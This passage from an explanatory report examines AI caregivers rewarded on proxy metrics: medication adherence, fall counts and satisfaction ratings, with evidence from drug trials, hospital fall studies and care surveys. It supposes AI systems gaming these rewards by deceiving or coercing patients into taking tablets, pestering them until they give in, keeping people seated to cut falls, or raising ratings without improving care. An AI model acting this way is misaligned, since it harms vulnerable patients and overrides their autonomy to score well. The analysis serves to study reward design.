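| Gone from the box | Pill count | Whether she swallowed it or threw it away |
| Swallowed | Care worker's signature or a phone camera | Whether enough of the drug reached her blood |
| In the blood | Blood test | Whether it is helping |
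| Effective | Blood pressure, blood sugar or symptoms | Whether the tablet was the cause |
| Still wanted | Her own answer | Whether she will feel the same next month |

The result can depend heavily on which step is measured. *Artificial intelligence–based chatbots to enhance medication adherence* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes an American trial of 28 stroke patients on anticoagulants (drugs that prevent clots). Fifteen of them used an app that reminded them of each dose and checked through the phone's camera that they swallowed it. By pill count, adherence was 97% with the app and 91% without it. Another review, *Digital interventions in medication adherence*, gives 100% and 50% for the same trial, probably from the blood tests. If so, many tablets in the comparison group left the bottle without having their intended effect, although 13 people are too few to estimate how many.

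### People who took their placebo

People who take more of their medicine often do better for some reason other than the medicine, so an adherence rate is often a poor proxy. The best-known evidence comes from the Coronary Drug Project, a trial that between 1966 and 1969 enrolled 8,341 men who had survived a heart attack. The men received one of five drug treatments or a placebo, and clinicians inspected their pill bottles at each visit.

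In 1980 the Coronary Drug Project investigators reported that men who took at least 80% of their placebo were more likely to survive than men who took less. The difference remained after they adjusted for many known risks. Murray and Hernán (2018), in *Improved adherence adjustment in the Coronary Drug Project*, put the gap in five-year survival at 10.9 percentage points.

Murray and Hernán also accounted for changes in the men's health during the trial, including their later heart tracings, blood tests and other illnesses. Their first re-analysis reduced the gap to 2.5 points. Their second used several methods, which gave estimates ranging from 4.5 points in favour of the men who took their placebo to 0.7 points against them. Each estimate has a margin of roughly ten points either way, so they don't prove that the gap was zero. But they fit the simple explanation that men whose health was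 failing took fewer tablets.

Clofibrate, one of the drugs tested, made little difference to survival. Five-year mortality was 20.0% on clofibrate and 20.9% on placebo. *A framework for the design, conduct and interpretation of randomised controlled trials* recounts that about a third of the men in each group took less than 80% of their tablets, so people wondered whether missed doses had hidden a benefit. Comparing men who took clofibrate reliably with those who didn't couldn't have answered this, because the same comparison made the placebo look effective.

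A meta-analysis in the BMJ by Simpson and colleagues (2006) found that people who reliably took a placebo had odds of dying about 44% lower than people who didn't, close to the figure for drugs that worked. People who reliably took a harmful drug died more often than those who didn't.

Some of the other associations are hard to attribute to the medicine itself. *Why is greater medication adherence associated with better outcomes* describes a study of women taking a placebo, in which those who took less than 80% of their tablets broke their hips at twice the rate of the others. It also cites a study that linked better adherence to fewer road and workplace accidents. People who take their tablets regularly may also be more careful in general, or be well enough to keep to a routine.

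No published trial has rewarded an AI caregiver for pressing people to take more tablets, so the effects have to be inferred. If an AI persuaded 1,000 men like those who neglected their placebo to take all their dummy pills, it would probably prevent almost no deaths over five years. A developer who took the 10.9-point mortality gap at face value would expect it to prevent 109. This is the causal Goodhart effect with a shared cause, since good health had raised both survival and adherence.

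Pressuring people to take their medicines could also hide useful information. If people tend to miss tablets when they are becoming ill, a falling adherence rate gives a nurse an early warning. If an AI got everyone to 95% adherence by asking until they gave in, the nurse would lose that warning even though people were still becoming ill.

Taking more of the prescribed doses of an effective drug helps, but adherence figures are a poor guide to how much. Chen, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Adherence with cardiovascular medications and the outcomes*, found that 20% better adherence to heart medicines went with 12% lower mortality among people with coronary disease. That difference probably reflects both the drugs' effects and other differences between patients who take more of their medicine and those who take less.

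The link between adherence and survival can depend on how adherence is calculated. *Does the association between adherence to statin medications and mortality depend* studied people on cholesterol-lowering drugs and found no clear link with death, after adjustment, when each person had a single adherence figure. When that figure was updated over time, good adherence was associated with a 25% lower risk of death. The updated figure may reflect real drug use better, but it also counts people as having poor adherence once they are too ill to collect a prescription.

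### Nineteen doses a day

The benefit of taking every prescribed medicine depends on how good the prescription is. Steinman (2016) reports in *Managing Medications In Clinically Complex Elders* that nearly 20% of people aged 65 and over living in the community take ten or more medicines. Drug reactions harm an estimated 5% to 35% of older people in the community each year and cause about 10% of older people's hospital admissions.

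Boyd (2005) showed how such a long list can arise without anyone making a mistake. She imagined a 79-year-old woman with chronic lung disease, type 2 diabetes, osteoporosis, high blood pressure and osteoarthritis, and added up what the guidelines for each disease recommended. According to Managed Care, a trade magazine, the total was 12 medicines in 19 doses a day, taken at five different times. To earn a perfect adherence score, a device would have had to get her to take 6,935 doses a year. In *CPGs may not be best for older patients*, Boyd warned that payments based on clinical guidelines could create perverse incentives for people with several chronic diseases.

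Two sizeable trials have tested the effects of taking patients off some of their blood-pressure drugs. OPTiMISE (2020) enrolled 569 people in England aged 80 or over whose blood pressure was under control on at least two drugs. Doctors stopped one drug for half of them. After 12 weeks, 86% of the group that stopped a drug still had controlled blood pressure, compared with 88% of the other group, though the first group's average blood pressure was 3.4 mm Hg higher. Twelve people in the first group and seven in the second had a serious adverse event, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

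Sheppard, Temple and colleagues (2024), in *Effect of antihypertensive deprescribing on hospitalisation and mortality*, followed nearly all of them for about four years, during which 72% of the reduction group and 77% of the others went into hospital or died. This difference, again, could be chance. About half of the survivors in the reduction group were still taking less medicine. The sample was small and healthier than average, but *Effect of antihypertensive medication reduction on short-term blood pressure control* reweighted the results to represent all people in England aged 80 or over on two or more such drugs, and still found no higher risk.

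The researchers had asked GPs to choose patients who might benefit from fewer drugs. Their suggested reasons for choosing a patient included missed doses and a dislike of medicines. An adherence score would count both as failures that need correcting.

The French trial RETREAT-FRAIL (Benetos, 2025) studied frailer people, 1,048 nursing home residents with an average age of 90. All of them took at least two blood-pressure drugs and had a systolic pressure (the higher of the two readings) below 130. For half of them, doctors withdrew one drug at a time as long as the pressure stayed low. Their average fell from 2.6 blood-pressure drugs to 1.5, while the average in the usual-care group fell from 2.5 to 2.0.

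During up to four years of follow-up, 61.7% of the first group and 60.2% of the second died. Exactly half of each group had a fall, and quality-of-life scores were similar. The researchers had hoped for 25% fewer deaths, so the strategy failed by their own standard. But the residents took fewer drugs without clear harm. The results are compatible with anything from a 14% reduction in deaths to a 21% increase, so a modest harm remains possible.

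Neither trial shows that it is safe to skip tablets at random. In the French trial, a senior doctor first identified the drugs each resident had to keep, and 55% of residents were taking at least one of these. Doctors halved the dose of some drugs for a week before stopping them, and restarted a drug at half dose if systolic blood pressure reached 160.

*Antihypertensive Deprescribing in Older Adults*, however, cites a study of 180 patients leaving hospital, in which the 48 whose doctors stopped blood-pressure drugs had about twice the odds of dying within 90 days. Those 48 patients may already have been sicker. *Optimising Prescription of Treatment In older patients with Mild hypertension* describes OPTIMISE2, a trial that aims to enrol 3,014 people and compare emergency admissions and deaths over a year, which should give a firmer answer.

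A pharmacy-based adherence rate can also make a sensible decision to stop a drug look like neglect. If a doctor stops a drug at the end of June, the pharmacy claims stop as well, and the patient finishes the year with about 50% of days covered unless somebody removes the drug from the calculation. Training a device on that figure would favour versions that kept patients from asking their doctors whether they still needed a drug.

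### When missed doses are dangerous

With some other medicines, a missed or late dose can cause serious problems the same day. Many people with Parkinson's disease need levodopa several times a day to be able to move. If a dose is an hour late, they may be unable to get out of a chair or swallow safely. NICE's standard for hospitals and care homes is that people take levodopa within 30 minutes of the prescribed time.

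Someone with type 1 diabetes who goes without insulin can become dangerously ill within a day. Missed epilepsy tablets can bring on a prolonged seizure. Newer anticoagulants wear off within about a day, leaving a person with an irregular heartbeat less protected against stroke. People who have taken steroid tablets for months can collapse if they stop suddenly, because their bodies no longer make enough of the natural hormone.

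A machine that never misses a reminder is well worth having for people who take these drugs, but it could do serious harm if it stopped reminding them after the first "not now". A man with Parkinson's who doesn't respond to a reminder may be willing to take the tablet but unable to reach it.

An overall adherence rate is a poor safeguard for these people because it counts every dose equally. Someone on 19 doses a day who misses one scores 94.7%, whether the missed dose was a calcium tablet or an anticoagulant. Under the 80% rule, a person could go without insulin on 73 days of the year and still count as adherent.

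Timing is important for levodopa but much less so for some other drugs. *Bedtime vs Morning Antihypertensive Medications in Frail Older Adults* (2025) found that moving blood-pressure tablets to bedtime made no difference to deaths or major heart and circulation problems in frail older people. Those taking tablets at bedtime had fewer unplanned hospital and emergency visits, but this was one of several secondary results. A device that required doses at exactly eight o'clock would suit levodopa but would probably be too strict for blood-pressure tablets.

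Extra doses can be as dangerous as missed ones. If a sensor doesn't detect that a woman with memory loss has injected her insulin, a second reminder may lead her to inject it again. Even the correct dose can send her blood sugar dangerously low on a day when she has eaten almost nothing, and the log would show full adherence.

### Refusing medicine

A person may also miss a dose because she has decided against it. In England, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 presumes that an adult can make her own decisions. To have capacity for a particular decision, she must be able to understand the relevant information, remember it long enough to decide, weigh it up and communicate her choice. Neither an unwise choice nor a diagnosis of dementia by itself shows that she lacks capacity. A woman with dementia who can't manage her bank account may still have the capacity to refuse a statin.

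A person's refusal of medicine is informed if she knows what the drug is for, what may happen without it and what else she could do. An AI caregiver might therefore need to tell her something unwelcome before it accepts her answer. If she lacks the capacity to make that decision, her caregivers must act in her best interests and take her wishes into account. This duty does not justify using any available means to get her to take the tablet.

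A device can get someone to take a tablet by reminding, persuading, deceiving or coercing her. Reminding gives her a cue to do what she already means to do, such as an announcement that her eight o'clock tablet is due. Persuading gives her true reasons and leaves her free to refuse, as when the device explains that her blood pressure was high last week. Deceiving relies on a false belief, as when the device calls the tablet a vitamin. Coercing penalizes her for refusing, as when the device keeps the television off until she takes the tablet. Repeated reminders can also become coercive if the only way to stop them is to give in.

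In a thesis on deception in caregiving, Abdool argues that deceiving a patient is wrong unless strong reasons outweigh the objection. Deception may be the best choice in very rare cases, often when a patient is declining with no chance of recovery and no other option offers a better balance of benefit and harm. A carer has to know the patient well to make that judgement, and an adherence rate contains none of the information needed.

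All these methods can produce the same entry in the log. If a developer trained a device on adherence alone, it would tend to learn whatever worked best on people who said no, with no extra reward for honesty. The right response to a missed dose depends on the reason for it. Chen and colleagues list forgetfulness, worries about side effects and complicated regimens among the common reasons. A reminder helps with forgetfulness. A woman who skips her water tablet because it keeps her near a toilet all morning needs to talk to a pharmacist, who may be able to change the time or the drug.

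### The Andersons' reminder robot

In Scientific American's *Robot Be Good*, computer scientist Michael Anderson and philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson describe designing a robot that could accept a patient's refusal of medicine. They programmed Nao, a small humanoid robot, to find a patient, bring the medicine, discuss it with them and email an overseer, normally a doctor, if necessary.

The overseer first enters five things about each medicine:

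1. when the patient should take it;
2. the most harm that could result from not taking it;
3. how long that harm would take to develop;
4. the most good the medicine could do;
5. how long it would take for that good to be lost.

The robot uses these to calculate how well each possible action would serve its duties to prevent harm, do good and respect the patient's autonomy. The balance changes as time passes without a dose. The Andersons set the trade-off by giving a learning program cases in which people had already judged the right decision, from which it derived a general rule. Under this rule, the robot should challenge a refusal only if accepting it would fail to prevent harm or would seriously neglect the patient's welfare. It emails the overseer only once the patient could come to harm or lose considerable benefit.

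For a vitamin tablet, a doctor might enter no harm from missing a dose and little benefit from taking it, and the robot would then accept a refusal. Missing an anticoagulant could cause large harm quickly, so the robot would ask again and report the refusal much sooner. Anderson and Anderson (2017) presented slides on a later version with more duties, in which a plain reminder scores 0 on respect for autonomy, a warning −1 and notifying someone −2. When a medicine falls due, the robot chooses the reminder.

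This design is better than rewarding every swallowed tablet, because the importance of a dose depends on what would happen without it. The design also lets the robot stop asking, which the upper levels of the response ladder proposed by Almohammadi and colleagues do not allow.

But the doctor's five entries leave out the medicine's side effects and the patient's reasons for refusing. The Andersons also assume that the patient is a competent adult, which excludes many of the people who most need reminding. The robot also depends on the doctor's honesty. A doctor whose pay rose with adherence could enter severe harm for every missed dose, and the robot would then pester patients while still following its ethical rule. The Andersons presented the robot as a first demonstration, not as evidence that patients were better off.

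### Trials of AI reminders

Chen and colleagues' review covers seven studies of AI chatbots, six of them randomised trials. Across the six trials, adherence improved by a pooled average of 0.69 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.17 to 1.22), conventionally a medium effect. Results varied so much between trials that this average does not reliably predict how any particular chatbot would perform. Participants' average age ranged from about 40 to 65 across the studies, younger than most people who receive home care.

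The largest trial, which Ho and colleagues published in 2025, measured only whether people had medicine to take. It involved 4,640 American adults with cardiovascular conditions, and the chatbot messaged people who were at least a week late collecting a prescription. Over a year, people in the chatbot group had medicine in hand on 63.0% of days, compared with 60.6% for those in usual care. The difference was not statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for multiple comparisons.

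A 2025 Spanish trial by Caballero Mateos and colleagues used a questionnaire instead. Among 85 people with type 2 diabetes, the share who reported good adherence rose from 59% to 72% with a chatbot-supported coach and fell from 60% to 52% without one. The coached group's long-term blood sugar also improved, so the coach changed more than their questionnaire answers. But it also taught them about their health, and they improved on a measure of body weight, so taking their medication more reliably may explain only part of the improvement in blood sugar.

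Chen and colleagues found significant gains in trials that relied on self-reports or pill counts, which are the measures a patient can most easily adjust to please a researcher.

In *Use of Mobile Application for Improving Drug Compliance and Clinical Outcomes*, Mehta, Rao and colleagues (2026) tested an AI app in Delhi among 360 people over 60 with more than one long-term condition. The app's maker funded the trial. After 12 weeks, the app had made no significant difference to blood pressure, blood sugar, cholesterol or satisfaction with care. The researchers claim better adherence in the app group, but their table gives that group the lower average on the adherence questionnaire, 7.09 against 7.61. A higher score normally means better adherence, so either the table or the claim is wrong. The app group was also less educated, and the researchers did not compare the groups' adherence at the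 start.

Reviews that focus on older people find little AI to assess. In *Digital and artificial intelligence-assisted medication management for older adults with chronic diseases*, only two of 19 randomised trials tested systems based on AI or machine learning. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in Medication Management for Older Adults* is more favourable and cites a personalised alert system that raised adherence by 28% over six months.

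Users may also ignore a reminder feature. *Use of AI to Predict and Support Medication Adherence*, a review on breast cancer, found one trial of an AI chatbot. In that trial, 33 of 958 participants used the reminders.

Research on devices for people who need care is at an earlier stage. Basapur, Gellman and colleagues (2026), in *A Comprehensive Self-Medication Management System to Reduce Medication Errors*, studied whether a medication device called HiDO was feasible and usable for people with dementia. *Effectiveness and Cost-Effectiveness of Using a Social Robot in Residential Care* is the plan for a trial of Tessa, a small robot that reads out reminders for the day's tasks. A care professional sets the wording, timing and frequency of the messages in consultation with the person who will hear them.

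RETREAT-FRAIL, which took residents off tablets, measured their quality of life, mobility and falls. Chen and colleagues' summary of seven studies that tried to get people to take more tablets mentions none of these outcomes, though some of the studies may have recorded them.

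## What happens when an AI is rewarded for fewer falls?

Reducing falls looks like a safer target than reducing missed tablets because falls do so much harm. The US health department's inspector general (HHS OIG) counted 42,864 falls in one year that put a nursing-home resident in hospital with a major injury (*Serious Falls Resulting in Hospitalization Among Medicare-Enrolled Nursing Home Residents*, 2025). Of those residents, 1,911 died in hospital, about one for every 22 falls. The hospital care cost Medicare and its members more than $800 million, or roughly $19,000 a fall. The count comes from hospital claims because the homes had left 43% of these falls out of their assessments.

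Women, older residents and people on short stays had the highest fall rates. Staff had already identified risk factors in most of the residents who fell, so a program that predicted falls would often have given them no new information. Homes with fewer nurses also had higher fall rates. This doesn't prove that low staffing caused the falls, but it makes sense that residents are safer when there are enough staff to come when they need the toilet, though that staffing is expensive.

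### The cheapest way to cut the count

It costs much less to stop people walking. Suppose a woman walks for 30 minutes a day and falls, on average, 0.0002 times per minute walked, or once every 5,000 minutes. Suppose also that all her falls happen while she is walking. Then:

expected falls a year = minutes walked a day × 365 × falls per minute

| What she does | Minutes a day | Falls per minute | Falls a year |
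|---|---|---|---|
| Walks as usual | 30 | 0.0002 | 2.2 |
| Walks less | 10 | 0.0002 | 0.7 |
| Walks less and has lost strength | 10 | 0.0004 | 1.5 |
| Stays in her chair | 0 | Any | 0 |

If her caregiver has her walk for only 10 minutes a day, she falls two-thirds less often. After some months her legs weaken, and each minute on her feet becomes twice as risky. She then falls 1.5 times a year, still a third less often than when she was stronger and walked more. The risk per minute would have to triple before the shorter walks stopped reducing her falls, and even then the caregiver would score best by keeping her in the chair.

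The doubling is invented, but a change in that direction is realistic. *Nursing care for hospitalized older adults*, a review of nursing practice, notes that limiting mobility offers some protection against falls but can lead to functional decline and unsteadiness.

A care worker with one client would hardly notice that she falls less often when she walks less. Her chance of getting through a month without falling is about 84% if she walks for 30 minutes a day and 94% if she walks for 10. If an AI system were trained on 2,000 such clients, half walking for 30 minutes a day and half for 10, its data would include about 180 falls a month in the first group and 60 in the second. If its developers rewarded it each month for fewer falls, it would learn to discourage walking well before the clients' legs weakened from walking less.

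### Medicare's payment rule of 2008

American hospitals have worked under a milder version of this reward since 1 October 2008, when Medicare stopped paying them extra to treat injuries from falls in their own wards. Wald, Richard and colleagues (2012), in *Chief nursing officers’ perspectives on Medicare’s hospital-acquired conditions non-payment policy*, trace the policy to a 2005 law on conditions that hospitals could reasonably prevent. Before the change, a hospital whose patient fell and broke a hip could bill for a more expensive type of stay. *Cost of Inpatient Falls and Cost-Benefit Analysis* describes a second penalty, added later, that cuts Medicare payments by 1% for the worst-scoring quarter of hospitals. Falls that break a hip are one part of the score.

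The money at stake for a single fall was modest, but many hospitals responded by setting a goal of zero falls. King, Pecanac and colleagues (2018), in *Impact of Fall Prevention on Nurses and Care of Fall Risk Patients*, interviewed 27 nurses and nursing assistants about the effects. Administrators sent them intense messages about preventing falls. The nurses came to fear falls, tried to protect themselves and their units, and restricted the patients they thought likely to fall.

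Hospital staff described the same fear in *Risk factors for manifestations of frailty in hospitalized older adults*. If a patient had once looked a little unsteady, the message became "don't get up on your own, press your buzzer". Some patients felt they needed permission to go to the toilet.

Three American doctors, Matthew Growdon, Ronald Shorr and Sharon Inouye, objected to this approach in a medical journal in 2017. ECRI's summary of their article, *Falls vs. Mobility* (2017), says they saw a "troubling underlying assumption" that keeping patients still reduces falls, and that they linked immobility in hospital to functional decline and readmission. *Limiting Patient Mobility in Hospitals May Do More Harm than Good*, from Inouye's institute at Hebrew SeniorLife, adds that helping patients to move may prevent falls that cause injury in the long run.

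It is hard to say how much less patients moved because of the rule. According to KFF Health News' *‘Fear Of Falling’*, hospitals have to report falls but don't usually track how often patients get up. The article cites a study in which patients aged 65 and over, all able to walk before admission, spent 83% of their stay in bed. But the study dates from 2006–07, so the 2008 rule can't have been the cause. Nancy Foster of the American Hospital Association told KFF that limited mobility might be an unintended consequence of Medicare's policies, but that the hospitals she heard from were getting people up.

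Patients who walked as few as 275 steps a day had lower readmission rates, according to *The unintended consequences of keeping hospital patients in bed* (KevinMD, 2019), a repost of the same article. Some of that difference probably reflects how ill the patients were, much as it did among the men who took their placebo.

The largest study of the rule is more reassuring than the interviews. Shorr, Staggs and colleagues followed 2,862 nursing units in 734 hospitals from 2006 to 2015 (*Impact of the Hospital-Acquired Conditions Initiative on Falls and Physical Restraints*, 2019). Falls dropped from 3.9 to 3.0 per 1,000 patient-days, and falls with any injury from 1.0 to 0.6. Fall rates declined by about 1.5% a year before the rule and about 3.6% a year after it. The share of patients in physical restraints also fell, from 1.6% to 0.6%, although critics had feared that the rule would lead nurses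 to tie more patients down. That decline had begun before the rule and slowed after it.

The study had no control group, so it can't show how much of any change was due to the rule. It also measured only physical restraint. One day a quarter, nurses checked each patient for tied limbs, restraining vests and other devices, such as bed rails raised on all sides. They would not have recorded a patient who stayed in bed because a nurse had told her to.

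### Do alarms prevent falls?

Hospitals and care homes also use alarms that sound when a person starts to get up, usually triggered by a pressure pad on the bed or chair. *How Staff, Patients, Residents and Families Perceive Mobilisation Alarms for Preventing Falls* (Stephen, Pu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 58 studies of these alarms. American nursing homes adopted them after a 1987 law discouraged physical restraints, because alarms seemed safer. In hospitals, interest seems to have grown after the payment rule. The review found no American hospital studies from the decade before 2008 and 13 from the decade after.

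The best-known trial of bed alarms, *Effects of an Intervention to Increase Bed Alarm Use to Prevent Falls* (Shorr, Chandler and colleagues, 2012), found no benefit from encouraging their use. It randomly divided 16 nursing units in one city hospital into two groups and covered 27,672 patients over 18 months. The researchers trained and supported staff in half the units to use bed alarms, while the other units had alarms but no encouragement to use them. The first group used alarms on 64 of every 1,000 patient-days and the second on fewer than two. The groups did not clearly differ in the change in fall rates (risk ratio 1.09, 95% confidence interval 0.85 to 1.53), in injuries or in the number of patients in restraints. The trial was somewhat smaller than planned, so it could have missed a modest effect.

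In Health Facilities Management's *Bed alarms fail to reduce patient falls*, Shorr explained that nurses ignored many of the warnings because so many were false, and that by the time an alarm sounded the patient might already have fallen. He still thought alarms could be useful as part of a wider programme.

Pu, Stephen and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the effectiveness of mobilisation alarms to prevent hospital falls using disinvestment*, tested what happened when 18 hospital wards in Melbourne reduced or stopped their use of alarms. First, a committee of managers and clinicians voted on how many falls the alarms would have to prevent to justify their drawbacks, including staff time and disturbed sleep. It chose 2 falls per 1,000 bed-days, about a fifth of the wards' usual rate of 10. Institutions seldom state how many falls they would accept in exchange for something else.

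In the wards that reduced their use of alarms, the highest plausible increase in falls was just under the committee's limit. In the wards that tried to stop using them, it was 3.7 per 1,000 bed-days, so the trial couldn't show that stopping was acceptable. Patients in those wards reported less sleep disturbance from alarms. Many wards did not keep to their assigned level of alarm use, which makes both results less certain.

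The trials don't show that alarms make people weaker either. *Nurses' experiences of using falls alarms in subacute care* (Considine, Berry and colleagues, 2023) reports that alarms had not changed patients' fear of falling, functional status or quality of life. Pad alarms may therefore mostly waste effort, a smaller fault than the one King's nurses described.

### Reducing falls while people stay active

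Exercise has much better evidence than alarms, at least for people who live at home. In a 2019 Cochrane review, Catherine Sherrington and colleagues pooled results from 59 trials with nearly 13,000 older people. Those in exercise programmes had 23% fewer falls than those in control groups (95% confidence interval 17% to 29%). Programmes of balance exercises and practice in everyday movements, such as standing up from a chair, reduced falls by 24%. Programmes that combined several types of exercise, usually balance and strength, reduced them by 34%, though this estimate came from fewer trials. The evidence on walking programmes alone was too uncertain to support a conclusion.

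The evidence for residential care and hospitals is weaker. *Preventing Patient Falls Overnight Using Video Monitoring* cites a 2018 Cochrane review of 95 trials in these settings, which found only limited or low-quality evidence for exercise, alarms and several other measures. Help with walking may prevent falls, however. KevinMD describes the Hospital Elder Life Program, which encourages older patients to move and aims to prevent delirium. In a study of hospitals using it, nobody fell while staff or volunteers were helping them to walk. This doesn't show how often patients fell at other times, but it suggests that a helper makes walking much safer.

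An AI rewarded for fewer falls might still not choose exercise. If the woman in the example kept walking for 30 minutes a day and exercise reduced her falls by 23%, she would fall about 1.7 times a year. If she didn't exercise and walked for only 10 minutes a day on weakened legs, she would fall 1.5 times. The AI would score better in the second case, even though she would be weaker. Only a 34% reduction from exercise, the best of the Cochrane results, would make the two fall rates roughly equal. Exercise also takes weeks to work and needs her cooperation, whereas a robot could reduce her walking today by putting her drink and the television remote beside her chair.

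### Dignity of risk

Many falls happen even with the best exercise programme, so somebody has to decide how much risk is acceptable. The phrase "dignity of risk" comes from Robert Perske, an American chaplain, who argued in 1972 that people with intellectual disabilities lose some of their dignity when others protect them from every ordinary risk. The same argument applies to an older woman who wants to walk alone to her garden bench. If she understands that she might break a hip, she is weighing the walk against that risk, as younger people do when they go skiing.

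The argument is weaker if she does not understand the danger. A man who has forgotten that his leg is in plaster hasn't accepted the risk of standing on it. His wish to get up still matters, because he may be in pain, bored or looking for the toilet, but it is a reason to help him rather than let him get up alone.

Families can reasonably reply that they too live with the consequences. After a hip fracture, a daughter may have to leave her job to look after her mother, or find her a nursing home. Stephen and colleagues found that families often believed alarms almost guaranteed that nobody would fall. They were mistaken about the alarms, but they had good reason to fear falls, which can kill. Staff expected families and managers to ask after a fall whether the alarm had been on. Some doubted that alarms worked but used them because they feared punishment.

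Regulators have to consider residents who can't complain. US federal rules require nursing homes to keep residents' surroundings as free of accident hazards as possible, and forbid restraining residents merely for the convenience of staff. An inspector has good reason to be suspicious when a home invokes dignity of risk, because an understaffed home could use it to excuse a fall that happened when nobody answered the call bell.

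Much of the disagreement therefore depends on whether anyone is available to help. If a worker can walk with the woman to the bench, she can have most of what she wants and her daughter can worry less. If she insists on going alone, the conflict remains, and a capable adult's decision should normally prevail. Stephen and colleagues describe care homes that involved residents, families and staff in decisions about alarms. People there called falls "less important than taking people’s freedom away". In homes without such discussions, people saw falls as a huge problem and overused alarms. These were case studies, so we can't tell from them whether discussion changed people's attitudes or whether homes that were already relaxed about falls were more likely to hold discussions. The care-home research largely lacked residents' own views, which leaves staff and relatives to argue on their behalf.

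### A monitor that says "please sit down"

An AI monitor could repeat the hospital staff's instruction to every person who tried to stand, at any hour. There seems to be no published trial of an AI fall monitor that also measured how much people moved, whether staff restrained them or how distressed they were. We therefore have to infer how such a monitor would behave if rewarded for fewer falls, using evidence from simpler devices and the arithmetic.

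Better sensors have not yet solved the problem. Haines, Botti and colleagues (2021), in *Disinvestment in the presence of uncertainty*, cite a trial of alarms that used motion sensors instead of pressure pads. The odds that a patient would fall were 1.54 times as high with the system as without it, but the difference could have been chance (95% confidence interval 0.91 to 2.61). Pu and colleagues note that cameras and other detectors might do better if they gave staff more time without raising more false alarms. They cite an earlier study in which 52% of alarms were false and a nurse who was not already in the room took 65 seconds on average to arrive. Software that recognised false alarms could make nurses trust the rest, but it would not shorten the time they need to reach the room.

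Suppose the woman stands up when no worker is free. The monitor can't catch her, so the surest way to prevent a fall is to get her to sit down again. A voice may do this better than a buzzer. Patients in one study that Stephen and colleagues reviewed said alarms rarely reminded them to call for help before moving, and a spoken reminder could help the man with his leg in plaster. But if a developer trained the monitor on falls alone, it would earn the same reward for keeping a woman who is steady on her feet in her chair all afternoon as for stopping the man from getting up without help.

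The count would also penalise a monitor for calling for help after a fall, which is one of the most useful things it can do. The camera system that Hoskins and van Ark describe does this, and Stephen and colleagues report that staff and patients valued alarms for the same reason, since lying on the floor for hours can cause serious complications. A monitor that detects falls well will record some that no worker saw. A provider comparing two monitors by recorded falls might therefore choose one that told people not to get up over one that found them after they fell.

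Whether "please sit down" counts as restraint depends on who is counting. According to Stephen and colleagues, Medicare reclassified alarms as passive restraint in 2017 because they made people feel less free to move, and advised nursing homes to restrict their use. In one study in the review, 30% of patients and relatives considered alarms a restraint, compared with 21% of staff. A Swiss hospital counted sensor mats as restraints, and they were the type it used most, according to Spennato, Lerjen and colleagues (2023) in *Prevalence, Risk Factors and Outcomes Associated with Physical Restraint*. The American survey that recorded a decline in restraint counted things that held people down, so it would have missed both sensor mats and spoken instructions.

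The wording and what follows it also matter, since different approaches could produce a day without a fall. "Your frame is by the door, shall I ask someone to walk with you?" gives the woman a reason to wait and lets her decide. Repeating "Please sit down" until she does leaves her little choice, especially if she has dementia and thinks she is in trouble.

The case for an AI monitor is probably strongest at night. *Preventing Patient Falls Overnight Using Video Monitoring* cites an Italian study in which 46% of falls happened at night, when wards have fewer staff. A monitor that noticed a woman sitting up at 3 a.m. could turn on a low light and call the night worker to take her to the toilet. But if the worker is busy, a monitor rewarded only for fewer falls could score better by telling the woman to stay where she is, even if she then wets the bed.

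## What happens when an AI is rewarded for satisfaction?

Satisfaction scores record the opinion of the person receiving care, which care minutes, medication rates and fall counts leave out. A woman whose night monitor keeps telling her to stay in bed could object if somebody asked her. But people who depend on care tend to rate it highly, partly for reasons that have little to do with its quality, and an AI caregiver rewarded for satisfaction can raise their ratings without improving their lives.

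### Why people rate their care so highly

English councils' yearly survey of their care clients found that 88.8% were satisfied with their care in 2024–25 and 2.1% were very or extremely dissatisfied, according to the Department of Health and Social Care's *Personal social services ASCS report, England* (2025). But only 34.4% had as much control over their daily lives as they wanted, 38.2% could spend their time as they wanted, and 45.4% had as much social contact as they wanted. People can be satisfied with their care and still lack other things they want. Clare, in Hughes and Burch's study, was content with her care but wanted company. Satisfaction scores alone would not have shown that about two-thirds of clients wanted more control over their daily lives.

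The general public has a far lower opinion of social care. Only 14% were satisfied with it in the latest British Social Attitudes Survey, according to the Homecare Association (2026). That survey measures public opinion of a national service, so it doesn't show that the clients are wrong.

Several things could push clients' ratings up. A client who is fond of her carer may not want to get the carer into trouble. She may fear that she will lose the help if she complains, especially when the questionnaire comes from the council that pays for it. If she expected little, ordinary care may seem very good. Some people tend to agree with whatever a question suggests (acquiescence), which affects yes-or-no questions such as "Do you like the food here?" more than rating scales. Someone with dementia may not remember the week's visits and may answer according to how she feels that morning, which could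 move the rating either way. We can't tell from the English figures how much each of these contributes.

Someone other than the person receiving care often helps answer the survey. According to the data quality statement in *Personal social services ASCS report, England*, 24.2% of respondents completed the questionnaire without help, and 25.0% had help from a care worker. Among people over 65 in residential care, 34.1% had a care worker's help. It must be hard to tick "very dissatisfied" when a care worker is helping with the form. In 8.2% of cases the person receiving care took no part at all, and in Luton the figure was 20.5%. Councils allow help because many people could not answer without it, so banning it would bias the results in another way.

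Only 24.4% of the people surveyed replied, down from 27.1% four years earlier. If 70% of those who didn't reply were satisfied, the true figure would be about 75% rather than 89%. If 95% of them were, it would be about 93%. The statisticians weight the replies to match the population, but this doesn't correct for differences in opinion between people who reply and similar people who don't.

High ratings that hardly change also provide little information. The share who were extremely or very satisfied stayed between 63.9% and 65.4% for four years. Most councils' figures have a margin of error of just under five percentage points, so two councils' scores must differ by nearly seven points before the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. At the national response rate, a provider with 50 clients would get about 12 replies, and one changed answer would move its score by about eight points.

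### Do satisfied patients fare worse?

The best-known evidence that satisfaction can accompany worse outcomes is a 2012 study by Joshua Fenton and colleagues, which linked a national survey of American adults to later deaths. *Elements of patient satisfaction*, a review of the research, reports that the most satisfied patients made fewer emergency visits but had more hospital admissions, higher spending on health care and prescriptions, and higher mortality. The most satisfied quarter spent about 9% more than the least satisfied quarter and had a death rate about 26% higher. One possible reason is that doctors who want to please their patients agree to drugs and tests that don't help them.

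Critics objected that illness could explain the result. People who are seriously ill see their doctors more often, may get more attention and may be grateful for it. Fenton and colleagues adjusted for health and chronic disease, but survey answers capture only part of how ill someone is. The ratings also came from a single year, and some patients died years later, when they might have had a different doctor.

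Higher spending doesn't prove that care was worse, either. *Primer on adult patient satisfaction in perioperative settings* describes a review of 61 studies on cost and quality. Of those studies, 34% linked better care with higher cost, 30% linked it with lower cost and 36% found no association.

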